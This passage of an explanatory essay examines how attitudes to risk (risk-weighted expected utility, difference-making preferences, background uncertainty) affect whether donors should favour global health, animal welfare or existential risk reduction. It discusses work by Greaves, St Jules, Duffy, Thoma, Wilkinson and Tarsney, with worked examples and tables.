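Greaves and colleagues do not claim that difference-making preferences are always wrong. They leave open whether morality includes more than benevolence, and suggest that many donors want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone who saves hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant, while someone whose sacrifice for extinction prevention changes nothing may feel that the sacrifice was wasted.

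The wish for meaning can conflict with benevolence even without uncertainty. In another example, Jon hopes that a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one. Greaves and colleagues doubt that donors who seek meaning through benevolence can consistently find it this way, and they call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". But they also note that some donors may prefer global health out of compassion or justice, and the paper's arguments about risk do not apply to those reasons.

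St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to something like difference-making risk aversion but objects that the standard version treats doing nothing as special. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a tornado if one acts and a 50% chance if one doesn't, but the circumstances in which acting leads to a tornado are exactly those in which not acting doesn't. The world's prospects are the same either way, but acting might cause a tornado or prevent one, and a risk-averse person gives more weight to the one it might cause. Nearly every action could have remote side effects of this kind, so this risk aversion may favour inaction in general. If so, it would not support Evie's health gift either, since saving lives also has unpredictable effects on the far future.

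As a remedy, St Jules considers comparing outcomes by rank, pairing the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and so on up to the best. In "Swap and sweeten", A then makes a difference of 10 at both ranks, while B makes a difference of 10 at one and 10 + x at the other, so the method favours B. It never favours a dominated option, and in the illustration with a 10% chance of extinction, the extinction gift is still worth only 0.0001. Evie could therefore keep her preference in that simple case. But Rio and Renzo would still both choose Safe. The method also loses some of the original appeal of difference-making, because it no longer compares what would happen with and without the action in the same circumstances.

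Another remedy is to treat each option in turn as the baseline. For example, one option might save one life for certain, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble can save at most one life fewer than the sure option, but the sure option might save 999,999 fewer than the gamble. St Jules argues that if utility is a concave function of the difference, this approach can favour the gamble, and so can support longtermism more strongly than expected value does. But the result depends on the model of risk aversion. Under REU with r(p) = p², each option has the same value when measured against the other.

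### How much these attitudes change the ranking of causes

Laura Duffy's report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) estimates the practical effect of several attitudes to risk. It is part of *Causes and uncertainty*, a series by Rethink Priorities, which researches how to do the most good with limited resources. The series examines alternatives to maximising expected value, and whether that rule really favours existential risk reduction above everything else. Existential risks include extinction and other catastrophes that would destroy the value of humanity's future.

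Duffy compares bednets, campaigns to free hens from cages, a hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia in the water of shrimp farms, and two kinds of existential risk project, one risky and one conservative. The risky kind has a higher expected value, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy assumes that the benefits of both kinds last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. Even the longer period is far shorter than the one Greaves and MacAskill use in their most cautious estimate.

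Rethink Priorities models these attitudes:

- **Avoiding the worst** applies REU to the state of the world. The bad states combine immense suffering among hens, immense suffering among shrimp, and the loss of humanity's future.
- **Difference-making REU** applies the same rule to the change that a project brings about. An existential risk project makes a positive difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
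- **Weighted linear utility** uses the same definition of a difference, but gives harmful results extra weight in proportion to how harmful they are.
- **Expected difference** counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, and applies ambiguity aversion to uncertainty about the size and direction of that change.

The scores below give the order of magnitude of the benefit or harm per $1,000, at moderate levels of risk aversion. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm, and 0 means between −10 and 10 units. The units differ between risk attitudes, so scores are comparable only within a row. "Long" and "short" refer to the two assumptions about how long the benefits last.

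| Attitude | Risky, long | Conservative, long | Risky, short | Conservative, short | Hens | Shrimp | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding the worst | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding the worst, strong ambiguity aversion | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference-making REU | −5 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted linear utility | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
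| Expected difference, weaker ambiguity aversion | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion | −5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes still ranks a risky project to reduce existential risk first if its benefits last long enough. But its lead over the hen campaigns is smaller than it would be for a risk-neutral donor, because immense suffering among hens is one of the outcomes this donor wants to avoid. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, the two causes are roughly comparable.

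Difference-making REU makes all four existential risk scores negative. This requires some chance that the project makes a catastrophe more likely, and risk aversion gives that chance extra weight. The chance of achieving nothing is not enough by itself, because a gift like Evie's, which at worst does nothing, can never have a negative value under this rule.

A little risk aversion is enough to produce this result. A risk-neutral person choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000 takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Duffy finds that anyone who requires a chance of at least 3% would reject all the existential risk projects under difference-making REU. If the risk function has the form p<sup>k</sup>, that corresponds to a k of about 1.3. The table uses a threshold of 5%, or a k of about 1.5, the same as in Pettigrew's main example.

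The answer changes if lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference. The long-lasting conservative project then ranks first at both levels of ambiguity aversion, while the risky one becomes harmful at the higher level. So a donor like Evie must decide whether she wants to prevent extinction herself or is content to make it less likely. If lowering the risk is enough, she has no reason to avoid a project that reliably does so, even though humanity would probably have survived without her.

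Bednets do not rank first in any row of the table. Difference-making donors who give up on existential risk would do better to fund the hen campaigns, which prevent over ten times as much suffering as bednets on Duffy's assumptions. These include a probability of about 90% that hens are sentient and an average welfare range of 0.29, which means that a hen's life can vary in quality 0.29 times as much as a human's. If the range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the hen campaigns probably still prevent more suffering than bednets, but less than ten times as much.

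Many of the inputs are guesses, as Duffy acknowledges, and the model leaves out the possibility of vast future suffering, which drives Pettigrew's argument. It therefore cannot settle whether avoiding the worst outcomes favours survival. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities reran the model for a companion report with revised figures for malaria, and the results hardly changed. It has since planned to use REU and weighted linear utility alongside expected value, partly to find projects that do well under several theories. In May 2026, it launched a fund that divides donors' money among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, after modelling attitudes to risk as one of the uncertainties that affect the split (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

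## Whether repeated choices and background uncertainty cancel risk aversion

The examples so far treat each gift as the donor's only gamble and mostly ignore uncertainty about the rest of the world. According to two arguments that drop these simplifications, risk-averse people should often choose as if they were maximising expected value. One is based on considering all of a person's risky choices together, and the other on adding uncertainty about parts of the world that the person cannot affect. If either argument applies to extinction, attitudes to risk matter much less to the case for preventing it.

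### A bet refused once and accepted a hundred times

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets would win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000.

This pair of answers is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. If the colleague would refuse the bet no matter how much he had already won or lost, he would refuse the last bet in the series. He should therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none. If he refuses the single bet only because each extra dollar is worth less to him than the last, his refusal also implies a strange attitude to money. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that once the colleague was $2,000 richer,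 another dollar would be worth at most 0.2% as much to him as one of the dollars he now risks losing.

Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), someone can turn down a short series of bets but accept a longer one. Suppose each independent bet has an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, utility equals money, and the risk function is r(p) = p². Two bets are then worth −200 + 0.75² × 300 + 0.25² × 300 = −12.5, while three bets have a positive value.

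| Number of bets | REU of the series | REU per bet | Expected gain per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 | $50 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 | $50 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 | $50 |
| 100 | about $4,155 | about $41.55 | $50 |

Thoma gives $4,004.56 for a hundred bets, which is slightly too low. As the series gets longer, wins and losses offset each other and the average result becomes more predictable. This leaves less risk for the risk function to penalise, so the REU per bet approaches $50.

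### Planning for a lifetime of choices

People rarely face a hundred bets at once, but they do face many one after another. Suppose the colleague gets the same offer every day for a hundred days. If he practises resolute choice, he picks the best plan for the whole series at the start and keeps to it, so he accepts every bet. Under the main rival rule, sophisticated choice, he treats each day as a fresh start and predicts what he will do later. He knows he would refuse the last bet, so on day 99 he is in effect facing a single bet and refuses it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. He wins nothing, although at the outset he would have paid up to $4,155 to force himself to accept the bets. Critics of expected utility theory often defend resolute choice because it avoids such losses.

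Thoma combines resolute choice with the demand that people consider a bet alone only if they have good reason to think that considering all of life's choices together would lead to the same answer. Otherwise, considering it alone is irrational. For a resolute person who follows REU, the answers often differ. Suppose cycling to work is reliable, with the same value as refusing Samuelson's bet, and taking the train is a gamble, with the same values as accepting it. With r(p) = p², a commuter who plans two days at a time should cycle on both days, but one who plans three days at a time should take the train on all three. A commuter who considers a whole lifetime of small gambles should choose roughly as an expected utility maximiser would.

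Defenders of REU therefore face a dilemma. If they accept both resolute choice and the wide frame, REU recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory when stakes are small, and cannot justify the colleague's refusal. If they relax either requirement, someone with a fixed risk function may accept all, some or none of the bets, depending on how far ahead that person plans and whether they keep to the plan. REU then offers little guidance, and the risk function no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk.

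Other philosophers have extended long-run reasoning beyond personal choices. Zhao uses it to argue that we should maximise expected moral value. Stefánsson argues that longtermism supports social risk-taking, because a government that considers all the risks its society will face should accept some policies that look too risky on their own. This argument works only if the risks are largely independent and society survives to face the later ones.

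### How long the long run has to be

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that the long-run argument is partly right. Given two options with different expected values, REU favours the one with the higher expected value if the risk function is continuous and enough other risky choices follow. But that may require more choices than anyone will ever face.

In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $50 on surgery that cures one person of blindness, or on lobbying that has a one-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson states that with the risk function r(p) = p², lobbying becomes the better choice after only 11 repetitions, but this is a miscalculation. Eleven attempts at lobbying have only a 10% chance of any success, which is given a weight of about 1% under this function. They are worth about 1.1 cures, while 11 operations are worth 11. Lobbying becomes the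 better choice only after about 320,000 repetitions, which makes Wilkinson's case against the long-run argument much stronger. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number of cures also needs more than 2,500 repetitions to prefer lobbying.

Repeated choices and background uncertainty do not remove every disagreement between risk aversion and expected value maximization. If two options have the same expected value, such as one certain cure and an even chance of two cures or none, a risk-averse person prefers the certain cure however often the choice comes up. And however many ordinary choices lie ahead, a single decision can have stakes so high that those choices do not offset its risk. Wilkinson gives the example of a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Thoma's conclusion covers only small stakes, but Wilkinson replies that a theory that differs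 from expected value maximization only in the most important cases is still a real alternative to it. If we reject resolute choice, people near the end of their lives are another exception because they have few later gambles to consider, so an elderly philanthropist writing a will might reasonably be cautious.

Wilkinson also thinks REU can still justify caution in everyday choices, but only with a more convex risk function than those choices would seem to require if considered one at a time.

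### Why extinction is different

Thoma does not discuss extinction, and the argument is hard to extend to it because the stakes are far higher than in any other choice a donor will make, and because gifts to prevent extinction are not independent bets. A hundred such gifts all bear on the single event of humanity surviving or not, so wins cannot offset losses as they do when Samuelson's colleague wins sixty bets and loses forty.

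Extinction would also end the series of choices, so no later success could make up for it. Repeating Samuelson's bet makes an overall loss less likely because later wins make up for earlier losses. But if a policy brings some benefit and a 1% risk of extinction each time a society uses it, using it a hundred times raises the risk of extinction to 63%.

Repeating the choice does not cancel much of the effect of difference-making risk aversion either. In the earlier illustration, a health gift added 1 unit and an extinction gift had a one-in-100,000 chance of adding a million. A hundred extinction gifts have a one-in-1,000 chance of adding a million, which is worth 1 unit under r(p) = p², while a hundred health gifts are worth 100. The two kinds of gift would be equally good only after 10,000 of each, and by then the extinction gifts would have eliminated the entire 10% risk of extinction.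 So the long-run argument does little to change how risk aversion affects the case for extinction prevention.

### How background uncertainty can make a gamble dominant

The second argument works even for a single choice. Tarsney first developed it in *Exceeding Expectations*, and its latest version is in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). It concerns people who care about the total value of the world, most of which they cannot affect. They do not know, for example, how good or bad life has been for the animals that have ever lived.

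Suppose one option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and another has an even chance of adding 3 units or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, but neither option stochastically dominates the other. Now suppose the value of the rest of the world is uncertain. Its most likely level is 0, and each step away from 0 in either direction is 20% less likely than the last. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows the chance that total value reaches various levels.

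| Total value | Certain unit, no background | Gamble, no background | Certain unit, with background | Gamble, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −10 | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| At least 1 | 100% | 50% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| At least 3 | 0% | 50% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| At least 10 | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 8.8% |

With the background included, the gamble has the better chance of reaching every level, not just those in the table. It therefore dominates, and anyone with a strictly increasing risk function must prefer it, however risk averse they are.

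To see why, take the chance that total value reaches 10. With the certain unit, this happens if the background is 9 or more. With the gamble, the background must be at least 10 if the gamble fails, but only 7 if it succeeds. The gamble therefore gives up half the probability that the background is exactly 9, and gains half the probability that it is 7 or 8. The comparison works the same way for every other total, so the gamble dominates as long as no background level is more likely than the two levels below it combined.

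This condition requires a wide background with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls slowly enough. If each step away from 0 were half as likely as the one before, the gamble would no longer dominate. It would also fail to dominate if the background could not fall below −10, because the certain unit would then guarantee a total of at least −9. A bell curve also falls too steeply at the extremes, although a wide one comes very close to producing dominance.

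Tarsney proves that an option with higher expected value will dominate if there is enough background uncertainty. Options with equal expected value, such as Buchak's three programmes, still cannot dominate one another. But wide enough background uncertainty makes risk aversion matter less in comparing them too, so risk aversion adds less to the value of existential insurance.

### Tiny probabilities and the case for reducing extinction risk

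Tarsney's second result limits the first. For any given background, an option does not dominate if its advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of a vast payoff. In the example above, a gamble dominates the certain unit only if its chance of success exceeds 20%, however large the prize. If the background were about ten times as wide, the threshold would be about 2%.

More generally, Tarsney estimates that a long shot dominates a sure gain when its probability of success exceeds roughly

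size of the sure gain ÷ spread of the background

Here the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of background value, and Tarsney assumes it is much larger than the sure gain. If the prize is large enough, its size does not appear in the formula.

Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, enough to save about one life through a health charity. On a cautious estimate, the same money lowers the probability of extinction by about 1.4 in 10<sup>13</sup>, and on a more optimistic one by about 3.5 in 10<sup>10</sup>. Tarsney divides both figures by 100 because humanity might survive without achieving most of its potential. For the donation to extinction risk reduction to dominate, the background uncertainty would then need a spread of about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives on the cautious estimate and 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> on the optimistic one.

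Tarsney's minimum estimate of the actual spread lies between these two figures. Tarsney bases it mainly on uncertainty about how many animals have lived and whether their lives were good or bad, counting an average vertebrate as at least one ten-thousandth of a human. Tarsney thinks gifts to reduce extinction risk will very probably pass the test, since even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate would be enough. If so, donors who care about total value should prefer the extinction gift to the health gift even if they are very risk averse.

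Maximising expected value might require some sacrifices that this argument does not. For example, it is barely possible that you are carrying a new pathogen that could kill everyone. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value might require you to avoid restaurants and wear protective equipment to work every day. Dominance does not require these precautions, because they reduce the risk too little to justify the sacrifice involved.

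### Objections to Tarsney's argument

The result depends on value being impartial and additive, so that the welfare of long-dead animals counts in the same total as the lives a donor might save. It does not constrain difference-making preferences, because the background is the same with or without the donor's gift and so cancels out.

Even for people who accept that theory, it seems odd that uncertainty about prehistoric fish could oblige them to take a gamble today, and Tarsney acknowledges that this looks implausible at first. But anyone who cares only about total value and rejects this conclusion must be willing to choose a stochastically dominated option.

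In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney also proposed that dominance might be the only test of rational choice, so that choosing one option over another is rationally required only if it dominates the other. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd and prefers to use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. The argument about extinction does not require dominance to be the only test. In the 2026 book, Tarsney treats it as a minimum requirement that any reasonable decision theory should meet.

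Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for humanity's future with tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined. In that case, expected value theory alone could not rank any real option above another. Dominance can still rank options against a background with no defined expected value, but Tarsney's result requires the effects of the options themselves to have a defined expected value.

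### Whether the result reaches Pettigrew's case

In Tarsney's comparison, a gift to extinction prevention might bring about a vast good but not a vast evil. In Pettigrew's model it might do either, because humanity could survive and have a long, miserable future. Background uncertainty can still make the gift dominant, but the uncertainty has to be much wider than in Tarsney's comparison.

How much wider the background must be can be estimated with a calculation that is neither Tarsney's nor Pettigrew's. Suppose the background is independent of humanity's fate and its tails fall off exponentially on both sides. Giving to the Happy Future Fund then dominates doing nothing only if the background's spread is at least about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> units, nearly a third of the value of the long happy future. If a hundred of Pettigrew's units count as one life, that is 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives, about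 forty times the spread needed on Tarsney's cautious estimate. Tarsney's minimum for the background is therefore too small to rule out Pettigrew's conclusion for every risk-averse donor.

Donors who are only moderately risk averse need a much smaller spread. At k = 1.5, prevention ranks above doing nothing once the spread reaches about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> units, or 0.5% of the happy future's value. At k = 2, it takes about 2%. Background uncertainty makes REU discount the happy future less heavily, because the first part of the gain lifts the world through levels of value it had a reasonable chance of reaching anyway. The reversal at k = 1.5 is fragile, since 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> units is only about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives, which is less than the spread needed on Tarsney's cautious estimate.

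Uncertainty about whether humanity's future will be happy or miserable does not count towards this background uncertainty, because it matters only if humanity survives. Other civilisations might supply the background uncertainty if they exist and could have futures as long as ours. But their fates may be correlated with ours, as in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example of two planets that both become utopias or both become dystopias. If humanity's future would be miserable mainly when life elsewhere is miserable too, humanity's survival would make the worst cases worse. Tarsney's result would then not show that risk-averse donors must prefer survival, because it assumes independent background uncertainty.
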